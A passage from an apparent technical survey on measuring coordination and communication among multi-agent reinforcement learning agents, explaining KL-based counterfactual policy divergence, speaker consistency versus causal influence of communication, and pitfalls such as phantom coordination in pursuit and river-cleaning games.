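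To find out what the players were responding to, Liu and colleagues replaced part of a player's observation with 10 valid alternatives at each step, drawn from a fixed distribution. They then measured how much each alternative changed the player's action probabilities, which they call counterfactual policy divergence.

### KL divergence

The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If an agent takes action a with probability P(a) given the true cue and Q(a) given a false one, the divergence is

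KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) ).

Suppose a player can only pass or dribble. With its teammate's true position, it passes with probability 0.8 and dribbles with probability 0.2. With a false position, both probabilities are 0.5. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

If the false position made no difference, the divergence would be 0. The divergence depends on the order of P and Q (swapping them in this example gives 0.22), so researchers need to use the same order throughout.

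The same change in probability produces a larger divergence when the agent is nearly certain. If the probability of passing falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the divergence is 0.071, but if it falls by the same amount from 0.50 to 0.41, the divergence is only 0.016.

The soccer players choose continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, from normal distributions. If a false cue shifts the mean of one of these distributions by m and leaves its standard deviation s unchanged, the divergence is m²/(2s²). Halving s therefore quadruples the divergence, even if the cue shifts the mean by the same amount.

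KL divergence would not have worked for the Army predators because their policies are deterministic. Each policy outputs a single acceleration with no spread, so any change in that acceleration would make the divergence infinite.

### How the players' attention changed during training

Liu and colleagues tested false positions for the ball, the teammate, each opponent separately and both opponents together. They tracked the effect of each over billions of training steps.

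| False position | Effect on the player's policy |
|---|---|
| Ball | Reaches an early peak, and is stronger than the effect of the other players' positions |
| Teammate | Levels off until about 5 billion steps, then grows |
| Either opponent alone | Also grows from about 5 billion steps, but stays below the teammate's effect |
| Both opponents together | Increasingly diverges from the teammate's effect late in training, as opponents come to matter more |

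Before 5 billion steps, the players mostly chased the ball. Afterwards they spread out more and ran at it less directly. The teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's, and increasingly so between 5 and 20 billion steps. Liu and colleagues infer that players learn to use a teammate before they pay attention to opponents, and they treat the whole progression as evidence of emerging cooperation.

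Part of the growth in KL divergence could come from the players becoming more certain of their actions, which would raise it even if they responded no more strongly to teammates. In related training runs, Liu and colleagues found that the weight on a term encouraging random actions gradually decreased.

However, greater certainty probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because it should also have raised the ball's effect, which had already peaked early on. It may still explain part of the pattern, so comparing the teammate with a single opponent at one point in training is safer than comparing the teammate's effect at 5 billion steps with its effect at 20 billion.

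Unfamiliar inputs are less of a concern than in some of the kitchen tests. The players and the ball start each match at random positions on the pitch, so the players have seen teammates in many places.

### Evidence from passing

The overall frequency of passes stayed flat, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance. Liu and colleagues counted a pass whenever two players on the same team kicked the ball in succession, which can happen by accident.

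They also tested a scenario in which a player with the ball has two opponents in front and a teammate to the left or right. They ran 100 episodes with the teammate on each side and counted passes and interceptions in the first 100 time steps.

After 5 billion training steps, the player always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate was. The two teammate positions produced 0 and 31 successful passes, with 100 and 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, they produced 76 and 56 successful passes, with 24 and 27 interceptions. Since the player was always trying to dribble at 5 billion steps, the 31 passes suggest that some passes were accidental.

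This is stronger evidence of coordination than KL divergence alone because it connects the response to something useful. But the later player also had 75 billion more steps to learn to control the ball, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to observing its teammate.

Falsifying the player's view in this test would separate the two explanations. The experimenter could leave the teammate on the left but show it to the player on the right. The player's skill would be the same with the true and false views, so a large fall in successful passes would show that its passing depended on the teammate's observed position.

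### What a changed action costs the team

At a single step, the reward lost depends on how far the action probabilities change and on how much the choice matters. Suppose a pass raises the team's expected score by 0.10 goals and a dribble raises it by 0.02. If a false cue lowers the probability of passing from 0.8 to 0.5, the expected loss is

(0.8 − 0.5) × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.024 goals.

If a pass and a dribble were equally good, the team would lose no reward. If dribbling were better, the false cue would help it. The KL divergence is 0.19 in all three cases.

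With more than two actions, the action shift still sets an upper limit on the loss:

loss at one step ≤ TV(P, Q) × (value of best action − value of worst action).

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In the example it is 0.3. KL divergence in turn limits TV, which is never more than √(KL/2), or about 0.31 here. A tiny KL divergence therefore rules out a large loss at that step unless the gap between the best and worst actions is very large, but a large KL divergence doesn't show that there was any loss.

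*The Trace Is the State* (2026) draws a similar distinction for teams of language-model agents, between how much removing one agent changes what later agents observe and how much that change biases the estimate of reward. Both are zero if an agent's message never reaches the others.

An action shift of exactly zero is more informative than a large one. If a policy has no memory and a false cue leaves its action probabilities unchanged in every situation that can arise in normal play, episodes with the cue unfold just like normal ones, so the reward drop must also be zero. A small shift does not guarantee this over a whole episode.

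An experimenter can therefore use action shifts to choose which cues to test fully. Measuring reward drops for all 30 Army perturbations would require 30 sets of replayed episodes for each predator, while measuring action shifts requires one set of recordings and 30 extra passes through the network at each step. The experimenter then needs to replay episodes only for the perturbations that change the predator's actions.

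The replays are still necessary because coordination is supposed to improve the team's results. *Multi-Agent Synchronization Tasks* (Fernandez, Warnell and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by two of the Army researchers and others, describes coordination as raising agents' performance beyond what cooperation alone could achieve. A measure based only on changed velocities can't show whether this happened.

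### Later measures of influence

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) applies counterfactual policy divergence to players with humanlike bodies. The experimenters move the ball, a teammate or an opponent, or change its velocity, and measure the KL divergence. These players have memory, which Liu and colleagues had considered an obstacle to the measure. If an experimenter changes only the latest observation, the player can still draw on earlier ones, so a small response wouldn't prove that it ignores its teammate.

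Other researchers have built measures of influence into training. In *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent responds to the average action of its neighbours. To estimate how much one neighbour matters, the method replaces this average with that neighbour's action and computes the KL divergence between the agent's policies with and without the replacement.

Jaques and colleagues went further in 2019 by rewarding agents for influencing one another's actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that this reward doesn't depend on whether the influence benefits anyone. An agent could earn it by repeatedly getting in its teammate's way, as long as the teammate reacted.

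*MAGIC* (2026) tries to avoid this by taking the team's results into account. It replaces one agent's action, holds the state and the other agents' current actions fixed, and uses a learned model to predict how the teammates' futures would differ. It then weights this influence by the team's advantage, an estimate of whether the team is doing better than expected. The accuracy of the model's predictions limits the accuracy of the result.

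*Before We Act* (2026) measures the value of teammates' responses more directly, in tasks where several robots handle objects together. It compares two simulations in which one robot changes its action. In the first, its teammates respond as usual. In the second, they issue the same commands as if the robot had kept to its original action, while the physical simulation continues. If the new action improves the outcome by 5 points when the teammates respond and by 3 when they don't, their response is worth 2 points. The paper notes that altering observations alone cannot identify this value.

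*IF-MAP* (2026) describes a test for language-model teams that is closer to measuring lost reward than changed actions. Researchers change one agent's prompt, leave the other prompts and the workflow unchanged, and measure the whole system's loss. They try up to ten versions of each prompt. But changing a prompt alters the agent itself, as well as what it knows about its partners, so a higher loss may only mean that the agent now does its own job badly.

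Agents that are still learning can also influence each other through their policy updates. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,456 simulated branches, in which researchers briefly altered one agent's behaviour and measured how far its action probabilities still differed after further learning. In one control, the partner did not learn from the altered behaviour. In another, it did, but the researchers then restored its old weights. The two controls gave identical results, and the paper presents this as confirmation that the measured response depended on the partner keeping what it had learned.

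## Message-sending agents: signals that carry information but are not used

Some agents can send each other messages as well as act. An experimenter can falsify these messages, just as they can falsify a teammate's position. Researchers often let the agents develop their own code for messages during training and then try to decipher it. Messages that reliably predict what their sender will do next are not enough to show communication, because the receiver may be ignoring all of them.

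*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. Most measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

### A sender that announces its moves to a receiver that ignores them

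Speaker consistency measures signalling. It is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) ln( p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ),

where p(a, m) is the share of games in which the agent sends m and then does a. SC is 0 if the messages reveal nothing about the sender's next action.

The causal influence of communication (CIC) measures listening. It uses the same formula, but a is the receiver's action and the probabilities come from an intervention. In one game, the experimenter gives the receiver each possible message, keeps everything else it observes fixed, and records its action probabilities p(a | m). Multiplying these by the sender's probability of sending each message gives p(a, m). The experimenter applies the formula to each game and averages the results over many games. CIC is 0 if the receiver acts the same way after every message.

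As in the first section, there are two stations, and agents A and B score 1 for going to different ones. A tosses a coin to choose a station and announces its choice before moving. B receives the announcement but always goes right.

A's message always matches its next action, so the correlation between them is 1. Each of the two matching pairs has probability 0.5, so

SC = 2 × 0.5 × ln( 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) ) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

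which is the maximum for two actions. The team scores only when A happens to go left, so J is 0.5. If the experimenter replaces the announcement with another coin toss, B still goes right and J is still 0.5. The reward drop D is therefore 0.

| B's rule | SC of A | CIC of A on B | J, true message | J, scrambled message | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
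| Takes the station A did not announce | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Speaker consistency is the same for both teams because its formula contains nothing about the receiver.

CIC can also miss B's sensitivity to messages that A never sends. If A always announced "left", that message would have all the weight in the formula, and CIC would be 0 even if B would have reacted to "right".

An older measure, instantaneous coordination, compares one agent's recorded messages with the other's actions, pooled over all games. Lowe and colleagues point out that it can miss cases where an agent's response to a message depends on the situation. Suppose the agents score for being apart in half of the games and for being together in the other half, and B always responds correctly. Whether the message is "left" or "right", B goes left in half of the games and right in the rest. Instantaneous coordination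 is therefore 0, although B used the message every time. CIC is 0.69 because it compares B's responses within each game.

### Scrambled messages in matrix games

To test these measures, Lowe and colleagues trained agents on matrix communication games. In each round, two agents see both of their payoff tables, which give each agent's reward for every combination of actions. One agent sends a message, the other sees it and replies, and then both act at the same time. Messages can affect rewards only by changing what an agent does. The tables were 2×2, 4×4 or 8×8, with 4, 6 or 10 possible messages. The agents' interests overlap only partly, so they have separate rewards rather than a joint one.

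The agents did not learn to communicate when the payoffs stayed the same from round to round. When the researchers drew new random payoffs each round, the messages began to predict the senders' actions. In the 2×2 games, speaker consistency was 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random messages.

The researchers then trained new agents, replacing every message with a random one before it reached the other agent. The messages could not help either agent, but each sender's original messages still predicted its own actions just as well.

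| Training condition | 2×2: reward | 2×2: SC | 4×4: reward | 4×4: SC | 8×8: reward | 8×8: SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.43 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Messages scrambled | 1.42 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.49 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 1.39 | 0.17 | 1.65 | 0.43 | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| Separate network for messages | 1.41 | 0.03 | 1.58 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

Scrambling changed the average reward by at most 0.03, well within the margins of error of 0.07 to 0.11 for these two conditions.

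This experiment compares different agents, because the scrambling took place during training. It shows that speaker consistency can arise without useful messages, but it doesn't show whether the normally trained agents were listening. CIC tests that directly. The lowest possible value of CIC as published is ln M rather than 0, where M is the number of possible messages. With four messages, that is 1.386, and the average in the 2×2 games was 1.408, only 0.022 higher.

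CIC was within 2% of its floor in 89.3% of the 2×2 games, 97.9% of the 4×4 games and 99.9% of the 8×8 games. Some receivers in the smallest games responded to messages, but agents trained on scrambled messages earned about as much.

### How a message can match an action by accident

Lowe and colleagues trace the correlation to the design of the network. Each agent has separate output layers for its action and its message, but both receive input from the same earlier layers. As the agent learns to choose good actions, these shared layers learn to separate situations that call for different actions. The message layer receives this information too, so the agent's messages also tend to differ between those situations.

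Suppose the last shared layer contains a number h, which is +1 when the agent is about to go left and −1 when it is about to go right. The message output multiplies h by a weight w and sends message 1 if the result is positive and message 2 if it is negative. For any nonzero w, the agent sends one message before going left and the other before going right. Its messages therefore predict its actions perfectly, even though w is random and training never adjusted it.

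Two conditions in the table support this explanation. Speaker consistency remained high when the researchers left the message output untrained, and fell sharply when they gave messages a separate network. They say the correlation disappeared completely in the second case. However, it was still 0.12 in the 4×4 games, compared with 0.008 for random messages, so shared layers may not be the whole explanation.

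The pattern also appeared when agents could remember the previous five rounds and learned with a different algorithm. In the 2×2 version, speaker consistency was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

The messages contained accurate information about the sender's next action, but the receiver could already tell what the sender was likely to do because both agents could see both payoff tables. When the researchers trained classifiers to predict an agent's action, leaving out its message did not significantly reduce their accuracy.

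Receivers with weak policies can also underuse messages. In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025), agents' messages captured the state of the environment well, but the agents coordinated less well than a comparison team. The paper suggests that their policies, trained only to imitate an expert, did not make the best use of the information.

### Silencing a trained team or training a silent one

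One way to test whether messages matter is to switch them off after training and measure the drop in reward. Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on this, because the changed input may disrupt the network even if the messages contain nothing useful. To compare algorithms, they recommend training each one from scratch with and without a channel. The team without a channel never receives an unfamiliar input, but it may learn a different way of working or fail to learn the task at all.

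In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025), two agents on a grid must reach two different goals, and each can send a 0 or a 1 at every step. On a 6×6 grid where the agents could see everything, one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after receiving a 1.

This difference does not prove that the agent was listening. Both agents could see the goals, so the goals could have been a common cause of one agent's messages and the other's moves. When the researchers set every message to 0 after training, the effect was small:

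| 6×6 grid | Success with real messages | Success with all messages set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see everything | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| Agents see only nearby cells | 31.89% | 30.26% |

Hill and colleagues take the drop to confirm that the agents actively use the messages. But a drop of 0.8 percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance. Each condition would need about 12,000 episodes for the drop to reach twice its standard error. The replacement also changes nothing at steps where the true message was already 0, so the test could understate how much the agents rely on messages.

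Training without a channel gave a much larger difference. On a 10×10 grid with limited vision, teams with the one-bit channel succeeded in 30.8% of episodes and teams without it in 0.0%. Missing information probably doesn't fully explain this failure, because the silent teams did worse than agents moving at random would. Two random agents would stand on different goals in about 2 of every 10,000 steps, so they would succeed in a few percent of 200-step episodes. The silent teams' training therefore seems to have failed, and the 30.8-point gap doesn't measure the value of the messages.

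*MUTE* (2026) continues training a team while removing its messages. It reports near-optimal performance in StarCraft combat tasks with 80–90% of communication removed. The agents could do without those messages once they had adapted, but the receivers may still have been using them before this further training.

Other recent work still treats signalling and listening as separate properties. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures listening by the reward gained when communication is on. It also redefines speaker consistency as the similarity between messages about the same type of event, which still does not account for the receiver.

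### Messages that receivers do use

Messages are more likely to matter when the sender knows something the receiver cannot find out. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a game in which one agent sees where a reward is buried on a 4×4 grid and the other has to dig it up. After training, they replaced the messages with random values in one test and with zeros in another. Performance fell significantly in both tests, so the result does not depend on the zeros alone. The same happened in a simpler game where only one agent could see the correct choice.

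*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) reports a starker result from a game designed around a private target. Over 600,000 decisions, the receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled message and 50.0% with none. If a receiver without the message can do no better than guess at 50%, the loss of information explains the whole drop, without any disruption from an odd input. But the task makes communication necessary, so the result does not show how often agents use messages when they have other sources of information.

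An experimenter can also falsify part of a message. In *Decentralized Master-Mind*, Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) trained large teams of agents to find paths through mazes without colliding. Before each move, the agents exchange messages four times. Each message contains the sender's current intent and a second set of learned numbers. The intent is a provisional choice of action that starts out random and changes with each exchange. The researchers kept the trained policies fixed and altered only what neighbours received.

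- Removing the learned numbers reduced the success rate only slightly.
- Removing the intent reduced it sharply as teams grew.
- Repeating each agent's first intent, without the later updates, did about as much harm as removing the intent.
- Shuffling the messages among the agents also caused a sharp drop.

The third result is especially informative because the neighbours still received an intent in the usual format, so they must have been relying on the updates. Vyaltsev and colleagues caution that these tests show what the trained policies rely on, but don't measure how well agents would do if they trained without that part of the message. In Grupen's cooking experiments, for example, new agents trained without orientation learned to use another cue.

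### Choosing a false message

Falsifying a message avoids one of the main problems with falsifying a partner's position, which is that the agent may walk into a partner it has lost track of. There are also often few enough possible messages to try every one, whereas a partner has too many possible positions to try them all.

But a false message can still be an out-of-distribution input. Networks often receive one of four messages as three 0s and a single 1, so four 0s is not a message. Suppose a receiver always subtracts 5 from its score for going left, and adds 5 whenever any message arrives. The two cancel out, and the receiver treats all four messages alike. If an experimenter replaces the message with zeros, only the −5 remains and the receiver may go right, even though swapping one real message for another would have changed nothing.

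Lowe and colleagues' formal definition of positive listening has this weakness, because it compares the receiver's behaviour after a message with its behaviour after a vector of zeros. By that definition, the receiver in this example is listening. CIC compares only real messages, so it would correctly be 0.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) notes that even a real message, if borrowed from another round, may refer to prices and events that don't match the receiver's history. It therefore draws alternatives from what the same sender might have sent in the same situation. A single alternative could happen to mean the same as the original, and then the receiver's action would not change even if it was listening. Averaging over several alternatives reduces this problem.

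*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) compares replacing a single message with silence to replacing it with whatever the same sender sent at the same step of the next episode. The second replacement preserves how often each message occurs in normal play, but the new message may not fit the current episode. For messages between language models, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) adds random messages with the same average and spread as real ones, to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message.

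## Pursuers and river cleaners: apparent coordination between agents that ignore each other

An agent's messages can predict what it will do even if no other agent uses them, and agents' movements can similarly suggest coordination where there is none. Two agents may move in step because both are reacting to the same thing, or lose reward together because one gets in the other's way. Grupen's thesis has an example of each, one from a chase and one from a game about keeping a river clean.

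### Chasing a faster evader

In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) studied three pursuers chasing one evader. The arena wraps around, so an agent that leaves on the right returns on the left, and the evader can't run away forever. At each step, every agent picks a heading and moves along it at top speed. The pursuers earn 50 points for a capture and lose 0.1 for each step without one.

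The evader follows a fixed rule. It chooses the heading θ that minimises

U(θ) = Σᵢ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ),

where rᵢ is the distance to pursuer i and θᵢ is the direction in which that pursuer lies. The cosine is largest when the evader heads straight for a pursuer, and dividing by distance gives nearby pursuers more weight. The evader therefore runs from whoever is close and tries to escape through the widest gap.

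Pursuers faster than the evader can catch it by running straight at it. To see what slower ones would need, the researchers compared several teams. Greedy pursuers always head for the evader and ignore one another. The pincer is a hand-written strategy that uses the positions of all the pursuers to encircle the evader. Two more teams were trained with reinforcement learning, but the pursuers in one could not see their teammates. Training began with the pursuers at 1.2 times the evader's speed and gradually slowed them to 0.4 times.

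| Team | Uses teammates' positions? | Captures at low speed | Angle of attack at capture | Instantaneous coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | No | Success drops once pursuers are no faster than the evader | Any | At most 0.15 bits |
| Trained, teammates hidden | No | Fails at 0.8 of the evader's speed and below | The same for each pursuer every time | At most 0.15 bits |
| Pincer | Yes | Fails at 0.8 and below | Any | At most 0.15 bits |
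| Trained, teammates visible | It can | Succeeds at 0.5 | A preferred angle for each pursuer, with some variation | Up to 0.375 bits |

The pursuers that attacked from the most regular angles could not see each other, and the pincer had no regular angles. Grupen and colleagues had expected coordinated pursuers to attack from well-defined angles and independent ones to attack from anywhere. Regular angles are better evidence of a fixed convention than of pursuers responding to one another.

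### Correlated actions and social influence

The score in the last column, instantaneous coordination, comes from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018). The pursuit study uses the version for actions (IC), which is the mutual information between one agent's action and another agent's next action. The formula is the same as for speaker consistency, but with base-2 logarithms, so the result is in bits. Jaques and colleagues note that it covers only two consecutive steps, so it misses effects that take longer. They reported the highest score for any pair of agents, whereas Grupen and colleagues averaged over all pairs.

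The formula can give the same value whether one agent responds to the other or both respond to the same thing. Suppose two pursuers, A and B, each step left or right, towards the evader. The evader is on each side half the time and changes sides between steps with probability 0.1. B's next move then matches A's current one 90% of the time, and IC is 0.53 bits. IC would also be 0.53 bits if B could not see the evader and instead copied A's last move 90% of the time.

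Jaques and colleagues used a different measure, social influence, to reward agents during training. To find A's influence on B, they replace A's action with others it could have taken, hold B's observation and memory fixed, and compute B's action probabilities each time. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely A was to take each action, describes what B would do without knowing A's choice. The influence is the KL divergence

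KL( p(b | a, s) ‖ Σ_ã p(b | ã, s) p(ã | s) ),

where s is B's situation, a is A's actual action and ã runs over all its possible actions.

For the pursuer that copies A, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 given A's move and 0.5 each on average, so the influence is 0.53 bits. For the pursuer that follows the evader, the probabilities don't depend on A's move, so the influence is 0.

One agent in their experiments did influence others through its movements. In Cleanup, a game in which agents collect apples and clean a river, this agent moved only when going after an apple. When it set off towards an apple that another agent could not see, its movement showed the other agent that an apple was there.

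Jaques and colleagues also found that agents whose actions were more often influenced by messages earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in another game, Harvest. They take this as evidence that the messages were useful. But the comparison covered 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, and settings that improved learning in general could have raised both sensitivity to messages and reward.

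### How greedy pursuers came to look coordinated

Greedy pursuers ignore one another, so Grupen expected their instantaneous coordination to stay flat as their speed fell, like that of pursuers moving at random. Instead, it rose slightly. He calls this "phantom coordination", meaning independent action that looks like coordination under the measure.

To find the cause, he watched three greedy pursuers moving at 0.4 times the evader's speed. They had no chance of catching it, but for 60 time steps they formed a triangle around it. One pursuer approached from above and another from below. The third was equally far from the evader in both directions around the arena, so it kept switching between left and right whenever the other route became shorter. The evader zigzagged in the middle until a gap opened and it escaped.

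Each pursuer was still following only the evader. Because they shared that target, its zigzags could make their headings change in related ways, and the triangle kept this going for many steps.

Averaging then hides how brief the pattern was. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps, as in training, and IC is 0.5 bits during the 60 steps of the triangle and 0.05 during the rest. The average is

(60 × 0.5 + 440 × 0.05) / 500 = 0.104 bits,

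about twice the score for the ordinary chase. A reader who saw only the average could take it for weak coordination throughout the episode.

The triangle is a plausible explanation for the rise, but Grupen illustrates it with one stretch of play and doesn't report how often triangles formed at each speed. Recalculating the scores without the steps where triangles formed would show how much of the rise they account for.

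The evader can also pass effects from one pursuer to another. If A turns at step 1, the evader can react to A's new position at step 2, and B, following the evader, can turn at step 3. A has then influenced B even though B ignores A. Changing A's actual movements would therefore change B's as well, but falsifying B's view of A would have no effect, because B's greedy rule does not use A's position.

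### The trained pursuers

The trained pursuers that could see each other scored much higher, and their scores rose as they became slower. Grupen and colleagues describe the maximum of 0.375 bits per step as information that the pursuers exchange through their positions. But these pursuers are also all watching the evader they surround. If they hold their formation longer than greedy pursuers do, the evader's movements could also produce more correlation between them. Pursuers that move at random don't help estimate this effect, because they don't react to the evader.

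Grupen and colleagues also counted high-influence moments, steps where IC is above its mean for the episode. These made up 10–15% of steps for most teams, but nearly 30% for the trained pursuers at low speeds. They compare this with Jaques and colleagues' finding that influence was above its mean in less than 10% of steps. However, that finding used the social influence measure, which changes one agent's message and computes the other's response, whereas a high-influence moment in the pursuit study is only a moment of high correlation.

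The percentage also depends on how evenly the score is spread over the episode. A team that scores 1 bit in 10 of 100 steps and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.1, and 10% of its steps are above that mean. A team that scores 0.1 bits in 30 of 100 steps and 0 in the rest has a mean of only 0.03, but 30% of its steps are above it. The trained pursuers also had a higher mean score, so this doesn't overturn the comparison, but the percentage adds little to it.

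The captures are better evidence that the pursuers used one another's positions. They still caught the evader when moving at half its speed, while the team trained with teammates hidden failed at 0.8 times its speed. In *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020) had found a similar advantage in an earlier version of the game. The teams in these comparisons were trained separately, so hiding teammates may also have changed what the pursuers learned about the chase. Giving the trained pursuers false positions for their teammates, but the evader's true position, would test whether they relied on their teammates' positions.

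The pincer pursuers use their teammates' positions at every step, but their instantaneous coordination score never exceeded 0.15 bits. The measure can therefore miss real responses between agents, as well as suggest ones that are not there, as it did for the greedy team.

Other measures based on recorded actions need similar checks. *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (Barton, Waytowich and Asher, 2018) describes convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology that tests how well one series of actions can be used to reconstruct another. In the researchers' earlier experiments, trained agents' scores were almost indistinguishable from those of agents programmed to act independently. Without the programmed agents for comparison, the researchers could have mistaken the trained agents' scores for evidence of coordination.

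### Two agents that lose reward together

For the second example, Grupen used Melting Pot's version of the river game, Clean Up. Apples grow back more slowly as pollution builds up in the river, and eventually stop growing unless some agent cleans it. Each agent earns its own reward of 1 point for every apple it eats. Grupen added 0.01 points for cleaning because agents otherwise took much longer to learn it.

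Like the cooks, the agents have concept bottleneck policies. Their concepts include the agents' positions and orientations, the nearest pollution, and the nearest apple. Grupen falsified the concepts and recorded each agent's reward, the distances between agents, and how often they stood idle.

The rewards of Agents 1 and 2 moved together across these perturbations. The two agents also spent more time idle and ended up closer to each other. One could reasonably conclude that they coordinate their movements and need accurate information about each other. Grupen argues that they don't, and gives a different account:

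1. Agent 4 leaves the apple patch to clean the river, and apples appear in the area it has left.
2. Agent 1 uses Agent 4's orientation and the position of the nearest pollution to decide when to go there and eat them.
3. When either piece of information is false, Agent 1's behaviour breaks down and it collides with Agent 2.

Agent 2 always has accurate information. It loses reward because Agent 1 is in its way, so the loss is not evidence that either agent normally pays attention to the other.

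Agent 1 appears to rely on Agent 4. Agent 4's orientation is a partner cue, while pollution is a public cue that Agent 4 changes by cleaning. Grupen describes the relationship as exploitation, since Agent 1 eats the apples that grow because Agent 4 cleans the river. It also counts as coordination in the narrower sense if the group eats more apples because Agent 1 follows Agent 4, but not if Agent 1 merely gets to them before another agent does.

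### The graph of intervention outcomes

To reach this account, Grupen compared the outcomes of all the perturbations. He put them in a table X, with one row for each concept he falsified in each agent and one column for each agent's average reward. He then tried to predict every row from the others by solving

min over β of ‖Xᵢⱼ − X₋ᵢⱼ β‖² + α‖β‖₁.

Here Xᵢⱼ is the row for concept j in agent i, X₋ᵢⱼ contains all the other rows, and β gives each of those rows a weight. The first term measures the prediction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights and multiplies the sum by α, which pushes most weights to zero. After this step, called Lasso regression, each perturbation becomes a point in a graph, and an edge joins two of them if either has a nonzero weight in predicting the other.

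The graph had a strong edge between Agent 1's nearest pollution and Agent 1's estimate of Agent 4's orientation. No edge connected Agent 1's concepts about Agent 2 with Agent 2's concepts about Agent 1. Grupen takes the edge as evidence that Agent 1 depends on Agent 4's cleaning, and the missing edges as evidence that Agents 1 and 2 don't rely on each other.

When he introduces the method, he claims only that similar outcomes "may hint at the nature of agent behavior". That is closer to what an edge can support, as some invented rewards for four agents show:

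| False information | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Agent 1: Agent 4's orientation | 4 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Agent 1: nearest pollution | 4 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Agent 1: its own position | 4 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Agent 3: Agent 2's position | 12 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Agent 4: Agent 3's orientation | 12 | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Agent 1 runs into Agent 2 in three of these rows, so the outcome in any one of them perfectly predicts the outcome in the other two. But an agent that doesn't know its own position would go off course whether or not it normally followed Agent 4. An edge between two of these rows would show that the two kinds of false information cause the same failure, but not why.

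The last two rows also match, because neither change affects any agent's reward. An edge could therefore join two cues that no agent uses. Subtracting the normal rewards from every row first would prevent this.

Missing edges are even harder to interpret. When several rows are nearly identical, Lasso may predict one from just one of the others and give the rest no weight. And if Agent 1 relied on Agent 2 but Agent 2 ignored Agent 1, falsifying their views of each other would have different effects, so there might be no edge between them despite the dependence.

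Grupen's own illustration has a similar gap. Two agents each choose between two levers and earn 1 point for the correct one. If both are right, Agent 1 goes on to choose between two doors for another point. An agent with false information about a choice can only guess. Agent 1 can expect 1.5 points if its information about the doors is false. It can also expect 1.5 if Agent 2's information about the levers is false, because Agent 2 then picks the wrong lever half the time, which keeps Agent 1 from reaching the doors.

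The graph has an edge between these two perturbations, and Grupen concludes that Agent 1's choice of door relies heavily on Agent 2's choice of lever. But Agent 2 affects only whether Agent 1 gets to choose a door. Agent 1's own lever matters just as much for reaching the doors, yet the graph has no edge between Agent 1's lever information and its door information.

The number of agents is a further difficulty. With four agents, each with concepts for four positions, four orientations, the nearest pollution and the nearest apple, there would be 40 rows of only four numbers. Many different sets of weights could predict a row of four numbers from the other 39, so small changes in the data might change the edges. Repeating the analysis on separate sets of episodes would show which edges were stable.

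Grupen found the same edge when he replaced rewards with distances between agents or with idle time, which makes it less likely that the edge is an accident of the reward data. But a collision affects all three measures at once, so the three graphs are not independent evidence for the explanation involving Agent 4.

### Checking whether a collision caused the loss

Each step of the account can be tested more directly. To find out whether Agents 1 and 2 rely on each other, an experimenter could falsify only what each observes about the other and check whether its actions and reward change. To test whether Agent 1 relies on Agent 4, the experimenter should replace what Agent 1 observes about Agent 4 with values Agent 1 has seen in similar situations, since an unfamiliar input could by itself make Agent 1 wander into Agent 2.

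Letting the agents walk through each other, as suggested for the cooks, would test whether collisions cause Agent 2's loss of reward. If Agent 2 still loses reward, Agent 1 may be harming it in another way, such as by eating apples that Agent 2 would have reached. Recording when each loss begins would also help, because a loss caused by blocking can't start before the first blocked move.

These checks matter more when agents share a reward. In the invented table, giving Agent 1 false information about Agent 4 lowers Agent 1's reward by 8 points and Agent 2's by 3. With separate rewards, the experimenter can see both losses and ask why Agent 2 was affected. With a joint reward, the experimenter would see only an 11-point drop and could attribute all of it to the value of Agent 1's information about Agent 4.

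## Grid-world hunters: replacing the partner instead of the cue

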